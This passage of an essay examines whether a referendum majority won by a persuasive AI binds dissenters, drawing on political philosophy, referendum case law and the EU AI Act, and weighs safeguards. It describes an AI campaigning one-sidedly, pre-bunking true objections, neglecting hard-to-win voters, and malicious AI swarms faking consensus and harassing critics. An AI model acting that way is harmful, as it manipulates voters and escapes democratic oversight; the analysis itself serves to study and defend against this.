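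Another approach is to compare support among people who learned about the bargain from different sources, such as the AI, a union, a newspaper or an assistant whose owner has no stake in the vote. If about 54 percent of each group is in favour, support doesn't depend much on the AI. If 70 percent of the AI's listeners are in favour but only 35 percent of everyone else, it does. However, people choose their own sources, so supporters may have been more willing to talk to the AI. Randomly assigning a sample of voters to different sources would rule out that explanation.

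Researchers could also test how many reasons the majority has. Before the referendum, they could show a random sample of voters good evidence that the bargain won't pay for any hospitals. If support in that sample drops from 54 to 51 percent, most supporters have other reasons. If it drops to 40 percent, its level before the campaign, the promise of hospitals accounted for nearly all of the campaign's gain. Any other reasons might also have come from the AI, so this test can supplement the comparison of sources but can't replace it.

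All of these methods rely on people saying what they think, and some may keep their disagreement to themselves. A bad result also wouldn't show that the bargain is a bad one, because the AI could be right about the hospitals and the voters right to believe it. But it would mean that the voters had little evidence for the bargain beyond what the AI told them, and that the size of the majority added almost nothing to that evidence.

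## What a persuaded majority may impose on those who still object

Tom, the farm worker who lives two hours from the nearest retraining centre, voted no. The bargain binds him just as much as it binds Nora, although nobody can claim he consented to it. Even if all fourteen converts changed sides for excellent reasons, Tom can still ask why he has to go along with them.

In his survey *Majority Rule*, Novak (2014) calls the reasons why minorities comply with majority decisions underexplored. The usual reasons given are that the losers agreed to the procedure beforehand, that majority rule respects everyone equally, or that majorities tend to be right. How well each reason applies to a persuaded majority depends on whether it matters how that majority was formed.

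### Agreeing in advance to lose

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argued that people who agree to form one community become a single body, which must move in one direction and goes where the greater force, the majority, carries it. If members could ignore any decision they disliked, they would be as free as before they joined, and the agreement would mean nothing. Locke thought unanimity was nearly impossible, since illness and business alone would keep many people away from the assembly.

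The comparison with physical force is poor, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out in *Five to Four*. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) raises the more serious objection that most people never agreed to anything. Locke counted enjoying a government's benefits as consent, but Estlund replies that nobody can consent without realizing it. But this objection applies to every vote ever held, so it gives Tom no special complaint about the AI.

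If people did agree to majority rule, Locke's argument mostly still works for the bargain, because it depends on how many people are on each side and not on how they reached their views. But it is doubtful that they agreed to this kind of campaign. In a later chapter, *Of the Dissolution of Government*, Locke writes that a ruler betrays his trust if he steers electors towards candidates who have promised him their votes in advance. He thinks representatives should decide after "mature debate", which they can't do if they commit themselves before weighing the reasons on all sides. Locke was writing about parliaments, and he didn't forbid persuasion, but in a referendum the voters decide, so his reason seems to apply to them. The agreement to majority rule would then cover a majority that the AI won through balanced conversations, but probably not one that had heard only the AI's side.

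In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau says that an assembly asks citizens whether a proposal fits the general will, not whether they like it. The general will is the community's will for its common good, and every citizen shares it. On this view, if Tom loses the vote, he was mistaken about the general will, and if his side had won, he would have got something he didn't really want.

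Rousseau adds that this holds only while the majority still carries the general will. He says in *Whether the General Will Is Fallible* that no general will is left once one faction is big enough to prevail over all the others, because the winning opinion is then only that faction's. An AI isn't a faction of citizens, but about a quarter of the winning side changed their votes after talking to it. If they were following its lead instead of judging for themselves, Rousseau's premise fails. However, any loser can say this about any majority, and Rousseau gives Tom little help in telling whether he or the majority was mistaken.

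### Equal respect for opinions

Waldron thinks a procedure has to give the losers a reason to accept a decision that they still consider wrong. Tossing a coin would settle the matter cheaply, but it would ignore what everyone thinks. In a choice between two options, as he explains in *Five to Four*, only majority decision meets four conditions:

- It settles the question, except in a tie.
- It favours neither option.
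- It gives each vote as much weight as possible in the direction it points.
- It counts nobody's vote for more than anyone else's.

The referendum meets all four conditions, since they concern only how officials count votes. This is the best argument on the AI's side. Discounting Nora's vote because she changed her mind would give her opinion less weight than Tom's, which is the disrespect majority rule is supposed to prevent.

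But Waldron writes in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy* that nobody thinks "any old bunch of people" may impose a decision on others just by outnumbering them. At a minimum, people also need free speech and freedom of association. He finds some merit in a further condition from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that a community must take the losers' interests seriously. The AI hasn't stopped Tom from speaking, but it is less clear that the people who outvoted him took his interests seriously, because most of them never found out what the bargain would do to him.

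Eisgruber (2012) argues in *Democracy and Disagreement* that Waldron's defence also has a gap. Waldron concludes that we should fall back on majority rule because people disagree about what equal respect requires. Eisgruber replies that majority rule is itself one of the disputed views, so it can't be neutral between them.

Christiano offers a different view in *The Constitution of Equality*. His principle of public equality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains it, requires that people be able to see that others are treating them as equals. Because everyone is biased and makes mistakes about other people's interests, treating people publicly as equals when they disagree means giving each an equal say. If Tom ignored the result, he would be claiming a greater say than Nora.

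The bargain meets this standard on voting day, because anyone can see that each person has one ballot, but the campaign does not. Christiano worries that algorithmic communication threatens political equality, because some people can use it and know how to resist it while others are vulnerable to it. Nor can anyone see how the AI treated people in private. It might have spent six hours with Nora and ten minutes with Tom because it had given up on him. Parties don't canvass every street equally either, but people can see which streets they visit, and rival parties can visit the rest. So Christiano's claim that people can see their equality fails here. The AI could fix some of this by publishing how it divided its time.

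### Reliable procedures and reliable persuaders

Under Estlund's theory, epistemic proceduralism, a democratic decision binds people because it comes from a procedure that tends to produce good decisions, even if it sometimes gets them wrong. The procedure has to do better than chance, and better than any alternative that everyone could accept, leaving aside objections from vicious points of view such as racism. Estlund's model is a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner is innocent still shouldn't release him, because trials are usually reliable enough to deserve obedience.

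This lets Tom obey the result and still think it a mistake. If the majority were almost certain to be right, as in Condorcet's theorem, he would also have reason to change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this as an objection to basing authority on the theorem, because democracies depend on oppositions that accept defeat without being convinced. Estlund doesn't base his theory on the theorem.

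Juries are reliable because witnesses are cross-examined, the two sides argue on equal terms, and jurors deliberate together. If the prosecutor instead visited each juror at home and the jurors voted without meeting, few people would think that the verdict should bind the jailer, even if the prosecutor had scrupulously explained both sides. Estlund's own example of a binding but unjust law is a tax that passed after the taxpayer's objections had been "aired and answered". The AI answered Tom's objection about the retraining centre, but in private, so the objection was never aired.

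The theory also poses a dilemma for the AI's defenders. If the AI can get any bargain through a referendum, the voters are right only as often as the AI is. If it chooses bargains no better than chance, the procedure fails Estlund's test. But if it chooses well, Tom's reason to obey becomes the AI's expertise, a reason Estlund explicitly rejects. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks of experts in general. Expertise doesn't give anyone authority over people who can reasonably doubt that expertise.

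Estlund's argument works for the bargain only if it is harder to persuade the public to accept a bad bargain than a good one. The more easily the AI can persuade a majority to accept a bad one, the less reason Tom has to defer to the vote.

### Limits on what a vote can do

Some decisions wouldn't bind Tom even after a perfect campaign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers distinguish two kinds of case. In the first, the vote has authority but something else outweighs it. A citizen may owe it to her fellow citizens to respect a vote for war, but have a stronger duty not to help in an unjust attack. In the second, the decision destroys the reason for obeying it. If a majority voted to take the vote away from farm workers, Tom couldn't owe obedience out of respect for equality, because the result denies his equality.

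In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano derives both the authority of democracy and its limits from public equality, which he thinks also requires liberal rights and an economic minimum. These limits hold however large the majority is, so if an AI persuaded 99 percent of voters to disenfranchise the rest, the decision would not bind the remaining 1 percent. Locke similarly thought that nobody can consent to arbitrary rule over herself, so no majority can consent to it for her.

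Losing farm jobs doesn't cross this line by itself. Waldron complains in *Five to Four* that people talk too readily about the tyranny of the majority, when a group can lose a vote, and lose something by it, without being tyrannized. The bargain's permanent ban on voters changing some laws comes closer. It restricts all of today's voters equally, as constitutions do, but leaves future voters with less say than people have now. It would be much harder to defend if the AI or its owners could rewrite those laws themselves. Locke thought that a ruler or legislature dissolves the government by putting its people under the rule of a foreign power.

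### People who always lose

A persistent minority is a group that loses vote after vote. The majority may mean well but never agree with the group about how to treat it well. Christiano thinks this violates public equality, because anyone can see that the group's interests keep losing, and so weakens democracy's authority over the group. The political theorist Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that strict majoritarians miss the inequality because they overlook the power that numbers give. A large, stable bloc gets its way over a small one even though each person in either bloc has one vote.

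An AI persuader could create such a minority without intending to. Suppose it brings one proposal a year to a referendum and tries to win with as little effort as possible. It will concentrate on the voters who are easiest to convince. If 30 percent of voters won't talk to it, or have distrusted it ever since the promise about retraining, it has no reason to try to win them over, because it can find its majority among the other 70 percent every year. Its proposals may then gradually place more of the burden on that 30 percent, since nothing it could realistically offer would gain their votes.

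Ordinary politics gives some protection to people who are repeatedly outvoted, because a party that is losing elections will look for unhappy voters. With one persuader and no serious rival, nobody needs their support. A single referendum would not show that the same people keep losing, since every close vote leaves a large minority. People would have to compare who lost in votes held over several years.

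### Winning next time

People who lose a vote in a democracy usually have some consolation in the chance of winning later ones. In a passage that Waldron quotes, Alexis de Tocqueville observed that Americans have a personal interest in obeying the law because today's minority may be tomorrow's majority. Someone with a 46 percent chance of losing each of ten unrelated votes can tolerate losing many of them, because her chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 2,400.

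This decision is permanent, so Tom could win the next ten votes on other subjects and still be stuck with the bargain. Majority rule normally settles a question for now while leaving people free to reopen it, and Waldron suggests that this combination may be one of its main advantages. The bargain settles the question without leaving people free to reopen it. Locke made a related point about tyranny when he said it is a mockery to tell people already in chains that they may free themselves.

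Irreversibility also weakens the political scientist Douglas Rae's argument that people who want to get their way as often as possible should choose majority rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his argument assumes that people don't know how often they will be in the majority and have no special preference for the status quo. But someone facing a single, permanent decision has a reason to favour the status quo if keeping it lets her decide later.

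This is a matter of degree, though. A country can't easily undo a war or a dam, and nobody thinks bare majorities should always be barred from approving one. But Tom can reasonably say that Tocqueville's consolation is part of what he usually gets in return for obeying, and that in this case he doesn't get it.

### What everyone else loses when dissent fails

Dissenters are useful to the people who outvote them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a lone dissenter may be right or may hold part of the truth that the majority lacks. Even if the majority has the whole truth, he thought, people who never have to defend it come to hold it as a prejudice.

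Mill also insisted that people should hear objections from those who believe them. He thought it wasn't enough to hear them from one's own teachers, in the teachers' words and with their refutations attached. Worryingly, the AI presents objections to the public in much the same way during its campaign.

The AI talks to thousands of farm workers and learns that many worry about the distance to the retraining centres. It tests several replies on other voters and finds that most are satisfied to hear that the government is studying mobile centres. It then raises the objection itself in every conversation and gives that reply. When Nora finally meets Tom and he mentions the two-hour journey, she thinks she has already dealt with that point, but she has only heard the version that the AI found easiest to answer.

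This method has respectable uses. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) recommends "pre-bunking", or preparing people for manipulation before they meet it. But pre-bunking might also work against a true objection. It would be a good sign if the AI changed the bargain in response to what the farm workers told it, for example by paying for a centre near Tom's village. If the bargain stays the same and only the persuasion improves, the AI is using the dissenters' objections to campaign against them.

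### Silence and false consensus

Dissenters can't help anyone if they keep quiet. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence" in which people watch for signs of what others think, and those who feel outnumbered say less for fear of isolation. Their side then looks even smaller, so more of them fall silent.

Suppose all 54 percent who favour the bargain say so, but a third of the opponents keep quiet. About 64 percent of the people speaking are then in favour. If this discourages more opponents, until half of them are silent, the figure rises to 70 percent, though nobody has changed their mind. Later surveys have mostly found only a weak link between feeling outnumbered and keeping quiet, so a real spiral of silence would probably be slower.

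The economist Timur Kuran studied people who say the opposite of what they think. He called this preference falsification and used it to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody. Many people who had publicly supported their governments privately wanted them gone, but they did not learn how many others agreed until some began to protest.

A secret ballot protects against both problems, since a silent opponent can still vote no. But voters still won't have heard the arguments that opponents kept to themselves. The ballot also doesn't cover conversations with the AI, which people may suspect of keeping records. If they politely tell the AI that they agree, its reports will overstate the growth in support, and publishing them could discourage the remaining opponents. Apparent acceptance after the vote is unreliable for the same reason. In 1989 people could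 act on what they had learned about one another, but Tom's neighbours might not discover that most of them regret the bargain until it is too late to leave.

Schroeder and colleagues consider what would happen if many of the voices in a public debate belonged to AI agents instead of real people. In a malicious swarm, AI agents keep separate identities, remember their past conversations, and pursue a common goal while varying what they write. They can join very different online communities, express the same opinion in each one's style, and like one another's posts. People who see this may believe that a majority has formed across party lines. According to Schroeder and colleagues, what people's peers seem to think changes their opinions more than evidence does. People would also mistake the apparent agreement for many independent judgments.

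Swarms could also attack critics with abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to how the victim responds. The victim might leave public life before anyone worked out that the abuse was artificial. People can also wrongly accuse real users of being bots. If Tom wrote about the retraining centre online, supporters of the bargain could dismiss him as a machine, and he might find it hard to prove that he was human.

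Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and haven't tested them experimentally. The best-known earlier campaign, run by the Russian Internet Research Agency in 2016, gives some reason for doubt. It relied on human operators. Its Twitter operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content. AI would make such campaigns cheaper and more adaptable, but it isn't known how much more persuasive they would be.

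If the AI with the bargain used a swarm, the 54 percent would still be real voters, but some of them would have deferred to fellow citizens who didn't exist. That would weaken Waldron's argument, because respect for everyone's opinion can't require Tom to submit to opinions that voters formed by following imaginary people.

### The danger of giving every dissenter a veto

The defender of the bargain has a strong reply, which is that if Tom's objection is enough to stop it, so is anyone's. In a country of 30 million voters somebody will object to everything, so those who prefer the status quo would always win. The status quo also has victims, such as patients who would have lived if the bargain had paid for more hospitals, and Tom would be ruling over them if he could block the bargain alone.

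The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated this as a trade-off, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The closer a voting rule comes to requiring unanimity, the less others can impose on you without your agreement, but the harder the bargaining becomes, until nobody can decide anything. A sensible person would choose the rule that minimizes these two burdens combined, which will usually require much less than unanimity.

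The reply is right about vetoes, and it would also refute the claim that a persuaded majority can never bind its opponents. But most of Tom's complaints could be met without giving him a veto. He has lost his job, the people who outvoted him never heard his answer, and he can't reopen the question. The country could do something about each of these and still accept the bargain.

### What the majority could do for the losers

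The most direct remedy is exemption. If the bargain requires people to use an AI doctor, the country could let objectors keep a human one. Exemption works badly when people share the benefits and costs. If the 46 percent who voted no didn't have to pay for the bargain, each of the others would pay about 85 percent more, and many people would claim to object so they could avoid paying. The country also couldn't exempt Tom from a change in the national grain market.

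Compensation suits him better. Paying 40,000 farm workers $30,000 a year for five years would cost $6 billion, or $200 for each of the 30 million voters. The bargain is probably a bad one if its gains are too small to cover that cost.

A duty to compensate would also block some of the harmful proposals that a persuader can get a majority to pass. In the factory example, the proposal would fail because the winning region's gain is too small to cover the other two regions' losses. But money can't replace a say in the country's laws. An AI that offered payments only to the voters it needed would be buying votes, so the payments should go to everyone who loses, however they voted.

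The majority could agree beforehand to a higher threshold for permanent decisions. Locke allowed communities to require more than a bare majority, and Rousseau wrote in *Voting* that the more serious the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity. The formal models of persuasion also support a higher threshold under certain conditions. With a threshold of 60 percent, the AI would have to gain 20 points instead of just over 10, and its 54 percent would not be enough.

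The drawback of a supermajority rule is that votes no longer count equally. If 60 yes votes are needed to overcome 40 no votes, each no counts one and a half times as much as a yes. Waldron doesn't think such rules are silly, and he discusses one in Nebraska, where at least five of the seven state supreme court judges must agree to strike down a law. Requiring a supermajority to accept the bargain is easier to defend if a mistaken yes is permanent and a mistaken no can be reversed, but harder if the offer will never come again.

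Delay does more for dissenters who never got a hearing. The country could hold a second vote a year later and accept the bargain only if it passed again. Tom and the other farm workers would have a year to reach the people who outvoted them, so they would get, at least once, the second chance that Tocqueville promised. Most of the campaign's effect would probably have faded by then, and the AI would have to persuade people again after they had heard the other side. A bargain with real merit should be more likely to pass the second vote than one that passed the first because of lucky timing.

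Rousseau saw that delay can be a problem, so his other rule was that the more urgent a matter is, the smaller the majority it should need, down to a majority of one vote when the decision can't wait. His two rules conflict when a bargain is both permanent and urgent. But the AI negotiated this bargain and may have helped set the deadline, so voters should ask whether the other side would really have refused to wait.

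## Rules and tests for votes in which the proposer persuades

Courts and electoral bodies have developed rules for governments that campaign for their own proposals. They did not have AI in mind, but the rules address the same problem, which is that the party asking for approval also has unusual power over what voters hear.

### When a government campaigns for its own proposal

Europe's main guidance is the Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). The commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, and its code is not binding. Under the code, the authorities must be completely neutral in elections. In referendums they may say which side they favour, but they may not spend public money on campaigning or engage in "excessive, one-sided campaigning". An impartial body must send voters balanced information at least two weeks before the vote, and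 voters should be able to tell who is behind a campaign message.

The AI negotiated the bargain on the country's behalf, so it would be natural to count it among the authorities. The code would then let it recommend a yes vote and explain why, but months of persuasive conversation at public expense would break the code even if everything the AI said were true. If a company owned the AI and paid for the conversations itself, the ban on public money wouldn't apply. The code allows limits on campaign spending, but AI conversations are cheap, so a spending limit might not restrict them much. A limit on hours of conversation would probably work better.

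The commission also wants a court or other appeal body to be able to annul a referendum if irregularities "may have affected the outcome". Nobody has to prove that the result would have been different. If a referendum is annulled, the country must vote again.

American law can strictly limit campaigning without overturning the result of the vote. In June 1974, California voters approved $250 million of state borrowing for parks. A taxpayer, Sam Stanson, sued the head of the parks department for allegedly spending more than $5,000 of public money to promote the measure. In *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held unanimously that an agency may not spend public money this way without clear authorization from the legislature. It left open whether the constitution would allow the legislature to give that authorization. The court quoted an earlier ruling that public funds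 belong equally to a proposal's supporters and opponents.

An agency may still inform voters if it presents the facts fairly. Posters and broadcast advertisements are clearly campaigning, and a fair answer to a citizen's question is clearly allowed. For anything in between, courts look at style, tenor and timing. They have treated some leaflets as campaign literature even though these claimed to contain only relevant facts and never told anyone to vote yes. This test fits the AI quite well, because its most persuasive conversations consist largely of facts. The AI is informing Nora if it fairly answers her question about clause 12, but it is campaigning if it raises the bargain every evening until she agrees, even if everything it says is accurate.

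Stanson could get the spending declared illegal without showing that the $5,000 had changed any votes. He had also sued separately to have the vote set aside, and he lost, partly because he hadn't alleged that the campaigning affected the result. The Supreme Court of California thought that ruling was correct. Under this approach, the AI's whole campaign could be illegal and the bargain would still be valid.

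### The Swiss test

Switzerland's highest court makes it easier to challenge a result. In February 2016 the Swiss voted on an initiative against the "marriage penalty", under which some married couples pay more tax than unmarried ones. It lost by 1,664,224 votes to 1,609,152. The government had told voters that the penalty affected 80,000 couples, but in June 2018 it corrected the figure to about 454,000. Uhlmann (2024) explains in *Beschwerde in Stimmrechtssachen* that the court annulled the vote in 2019 because the authorities had not been objective and transparent and their errors could have influenced such a close result. The court had never annulled a national vote before, according to Tschentscher, Gutmann and Ruchti (2019).

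The complainants didn't have to prove that the right figure would have changed the result. Seferovic (2013) explains why in *Die Kassation von mangelhaften Volksabstimmungen auf Bundesebene*. If officials leave out a known number of ballots, the court can check whether those ballots could have changed the result. But nobody can count the votes that wrong information changed, so it is enough that a serious error may have influenced the result. In practice, the margin matters most. The government of the canton of Neuchâtel once secretly gave 10,000 francs to a campaign committee. The court called this a crass violation but let the vote stand because the margin was very large.

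The bargain passed by eight points, and a Swiss court might well decide that one wrong figure couldn't account for so many votes. That reasoning makes sense for an error in an official leaflet, but less sense for a very effective persuader, because a more successful campaign widens the margin and so makes the result harder to overturn.

Annulment is also harder after voters approve a proposal. In 2008 a Swiss corporate tax reform passed by fewer than 20,000 votes. The government had predicted that it would cost at most 933 million francs, but three years later it put the cost at four to six billion over ten years. The court accepted that careful forecasts can turn out wrong, but objected that officials hadn't told voters that some of the losses couldn't be reliably estimated. It still left the law in force because companies had already relied on it. Annulling the 2016 vote was easier because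 the initiative had failed and no law depended on the result.

Seferovic thinks the court should have annulled the 2008 vote and kept the law in force only until a new vote, as it had once done with a Zurich tax law. The country couldn't do that with a bargain it can't leave. It could delay the bargain until the time for legal challenges had passed, but one of the two Swiss errors took over two years to come out and the other took about three.

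The Swiss rules allow experts to speak. The same court (Tribunal fédéral, 2018) let the Swiss National Bank publish its arguments before a vote on the monetary system. It found that voters had an important interest in the bank's view because of its expertise, and that the bank had been objective enough despite some possible simplifications. The AI could likewise argue that voters have an interest in its view because of what it knows about the bargain, but it would have to accept the same duty of objectivity.

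### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the whole 2024 presidential election because of one candidate's campaign. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent of the vote, after a surge of support on TikTok. The court ruled on 6 December, two days before the run-off, when Romanians abroad were already voting. It found that undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology, including AI, had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage.

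The court didn't estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. Georgescu had finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, who missed the run-off.

Critics objected that the court acted on its own initiative, only four days after confirming the first-round result. The court relied on declassified intelligence summaries that described suspicious accounts and payments but didn't show how many people they had persuaded. Elena Lasconi, who was due to face Georgescu in the run-off, condemned the decision. In January 2025 the Venice Commission said that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, should explain their reasons fully and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

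The criticism is worth taking seriously even if the campaign was as bad as the court thought. If judges can annul a vote because a campaign was effective, without knowing how effective, a government could use the same power against any result it dislikes. So there are good reasons to require a specific fault, such as a lie or hidden money, before annulling a vote. But that requirement would not cover an AI that wins openly and honestly.

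### What EU law would forbid

If the country belongs to the EU, two more laws apply. The regulation on political advertising, which took effect in October 2025, covers paid and in-house messages designed to influence a referendum. These messages must carry a label that identifies them as political advertising and names the sponsor. Online campaigns may use personal data to target people only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Campaigns may not use sensitive data, such as data on political opinions, religion or health, to profile people.

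It isn't clear how rules for advertisements apply to a conversation that the voter starts. An AI that remembered Nora's political opinions and used them to choose its arguments might well be profiling her. But personal information makes an AI only slightly more persuasive, so it could stop personalizing its arguments and lose hardly any votes.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI altogether. For manipulation, the ban has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

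- The AI uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The result is significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to be.

Article 5 also bans AI that does significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Lying to Nora about the farm jobs would probably meet the first two conditions. Winning her vote by a lie is less certain to count as significant harm, though 40,000 people losing their jobs might. Whether the selective conversation is banned depends on whether leaving out a fact is a deceptive technique. The balanced conversation doesn't meet the first condition, so the AI may have it with any number of people. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban likewise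 doesn't cover transparent persuasion that respects people's autonomy.

The Act separately classes AI systems intended to influence referendums as high-risk, which will mean duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties don't apply yet, and they wouldn't limit how many people a system may persuade.

An honest but overwhelming persuader could therefore comply with both laws if it labelled its messages and didn't profile anyone. This may be the right outcome, since a law against persuading too many people would restrict good arguments as well as bad ones. But any protection against such a persuader then has to come from the rules of the vote.

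### Publishing every message

Publication is meant to stop the AI from telling different groups different things, and in Titova's model it does. It would also expose lies, even if inspectors read only a small sample of the conversations. Suppose the AI tells one listener in every 1,000 that the bargain will eliminate no farm jobs. Over ten million conversations, that misleads 10,000 people. Inspectors who read 3,000 conversations chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one lie, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 0.05.

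Inspectors who only read the conversations wouldn't notice a slightly warmer tone about the benefits, or an order of arguments that favours yes. They would have to compare thousands of conversations statistically, or make the AI vary the order of its arguments at random. Removing names from the published conversations also wouldn't always hide who the voters were. Labels that say only that a message came from an AI give voters less information, and some people will evade them. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* recommends compulsory watermarks on AI-generated political content but says that some models can already erase them.

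Even if publication works perfectly, it makes no difference to an AI that gives everyone the same honest case, because the AI has nothing to hide.

### An equally capable AI for the other side

The voters in the campaign heard only one skilled speaker. An AI arguing for a no vote would give them a second. This fits the Venice Commission's principle that supporters and opponents should have equal opportunities, which can include equal public funding.

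Most experiments on competing messages predate persuasive AI. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when people heard strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. In 2010 they found that people who heard the two sides at different times tended to give more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models debate questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. That is encouraging, but each question had a right answer and the debaters could use verified quotations from the story, whereas people voting on how to weigh lives against self-government would have no such text to check.

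The arithmetic suggests how much a rival would matter. If each AI talks to everyone on the opposing side and converts a share c of them, the yes vote in percent is

40 + 60c − 40c = 40 + 20c.

This exceeds 50 only if c is more than one half, and the highest rate in the experiments was 48 percent. So two equally persuasive AIs would narrow the original majority but probably wouldn't reverse it. If the bargain won anyway, the yes side must have converted a larger share of its listeners than the no side. Since the two AIs are equally capable, a plausible explanation would be that the yes side had the stronger case. A loss would be harder to interpret, because it may be easier to talk people out of a big change than into one.

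The safeguard fails if the rival can't see the records of the negotiation. The rival would also need to be a different kind of model, or it might overlook the same flaws. And supporters of the bargain may never agree to talk to the rival.

### Waiting before the vote

A delay before a vote is supposed to prevent it from being held just when support peaks. The Venice Commission wants at least four weeks between calling a referendum and holding it, and considerably longer if the public hasn't discussed the subject widely. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* proposes a compulsory period of moderated public debate after a citizens' initiative qualifies for the ballot. Its example of haste is Qatar's November 2024 vote, held a few weeks after the emir announced it, in which 90.6 percent of voters approved ending elections for the legislature.

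A longer campaign also gives the AI more time to talk, so the delay would have to include a period in which it stays silent. If the effect on votes fades as the effect on survey answers did in the experiments, the AI would have to gain about 25 points, raising support to 65 percent, to have ten left after a month of silence. To have ten left after five to ten months, it would have to gain over 70 points, which is impossible because only 60 percent of voters initially opposed the bargain. Half a year of silence would therefore probably defeat nearly any campaign that relied on a single conversation with each voter.

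A long silence may be too effective. People can forget a good reason as well as a bad one, so it favours whatever they thought before. It would also be hard to enforce, because the AI's supporters could keep repeating its arguments and voters would keep asking their assistants about the bargain.

### A higher threshold

The formal proofs show that, under certain conditions, requiring a supermajority forces the persuader to supply better evidence. It also protects against a bloc of voters who copy the AI. In the adviser model, voters who don't copy the AI vote yes 55 percent of the time if the bargain is good and 45 percent if it is bad.

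| Voters who copy the AI | Yes vote for a good bargain | Yes vote for a bad bargain | Passes with a simple majority | Passes with a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 48% | Only the good one | Neither |
| 20% | 64% | 56% | Both | Only the good one |
| 30% | 69% | 62% | Both | Both |

The 60 percent threshold separates good bargains from bad ones when between 11 and 27 percent of voters copy the AI. If fewer voters copy it, the threshold also blocks good bargains, and if more do, it passes good and bad bargains alike. So the right threshold depends on how influential the AI is, which the country may not know until after the vote.

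A country also has to set the threshold before it sees the polls, because otherwise whichever side expects to lose will try to change it. The Venice Commission accepts special majorities for matters of fundamental constitutional significance, but it doesn't want countries to adopt referendum rules for one particular vote.

### Voting twice

A second vote helps if the first one passed because of lucky timing. Suppose a weak bargain has a 30 percent chance of passing on any given day, depending on the news. If it has to pass twice, and the two votes are independent, its chance falls to 9 percent. But if the proposer may try again after each defeat, the chance of winning at least one of three votes is 66 percent. The rule therefore has to require two yes votes and make a no vote final for some time. The Venice Commission considers it acceptable to exclude new requests for a referendum on the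 same issue for a certain period.

The persuader can defeat the safeguard of a second vote by running the same campaign again. The second vote also comes too early to catch errors like the Swiss ones unless the country waits years to hold it. If the second vote depends on a court, it may never happen. After the 2019 annulment, Euronews (2019) reported that the Swiss judges thought voters should be allowed a re-run. The campaigners withdrew their initiative in February 2020, and the Tribunal fédéral's *Initiative « Pour le couple et la famille »* (2020) confirmed that they were entitled to withdraw it.

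### A panel the AI never talked to

None of these safeguards measures how much of the majority depends on the persuader. A comparison group could help estimate this. Before the campaign starts, an independent body would draw 100,000 voters at random and forbid the AI to contact them. It would secretly choose 1,000 of them, who would agree not to consult the AI. Shortly before the vote, it would give this panel a balanced briefing, much as in a deliberative poll, and ask how they would vote. For example, 41 percent of the panel might support the bargain, while the exposed public then approves it with 54 percent.

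The margin of error for the panel is 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. The 54 percent has no sampling error because it is a count of everyone's votes. The gap is therefore 13 points, give or take 3, which is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in the panel's selection.

Some of the usual flaws in such panels cannot explain the gap either. If a fifth of the members had heard the AI's case from friends and supported the bargain as strongly as the public did, support among the rest would be about 38 percent, so the true gap would be larger. A more serious problem is that people who agree to avoid the AI may have distrusted it from the start. But if half of those invited refused, the refusers would have to support the bargain at 67 percent to bring the average up to the public's 54 percent.

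So the gap is good evidence that similar voters would have rejected the bargain if they had been informed differently. The AI can no longer claim that anyone who heard a fair account would have agreed.

The AI's conversations may not have caused the whole gap, because the panel not only missed them but also had a briefing that the public didn't get. Two more random samples of 1,000 would help to separate the two effects.

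| Group | AI free to contact them | Balanced briefing | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | No | 54% |
| Panel | No | Yes | 41% |
| Second sample | No | No | To be measured |
| Third sample | Yes | Yes | To be measured |

If support in the second sample is also near 41 percent, the briefing changed little and the AI's conversations explain most of the gap. If it is near 54, either the briefing turned the panel against the bargain or the campaign reached people who had never talked to the AI. If support in the third sample falls to about 41 percent, the AI's gains don't survive a balanced account from somebody else. If it stays at 54, the gains do survive, but the test can't show whether that is because the AI had good arguments that the briefing left out or because its influence is hard to undo.

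It also can't show whether the AI lied, whether the bargain is good or whether Nora's own consent is sound. A net gap of 13 points doesn't identify the people who would have voted differently. The 41 percent isn't the public's undistorted opinion either, because the briefing also shaped it, and an afternoon with a good briefing may teach people less than months of honest conversation.

The panel shouldn't have a veto, because that would let 1,000 people overrule 30 million. A country could decide beforehand that a gap of more than, say, five points between the panel's vote and the public's leads to a public inquiry and a second vote. The proposer would then have a strong interest in what the panel's briefing says. If the AI is the only party that fully understands the bargain, the people writing the briefing may have to ask it for help. The panel and the public would both depend on the AI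 for their facts, so a small gap between their votes would be much less reassuring.
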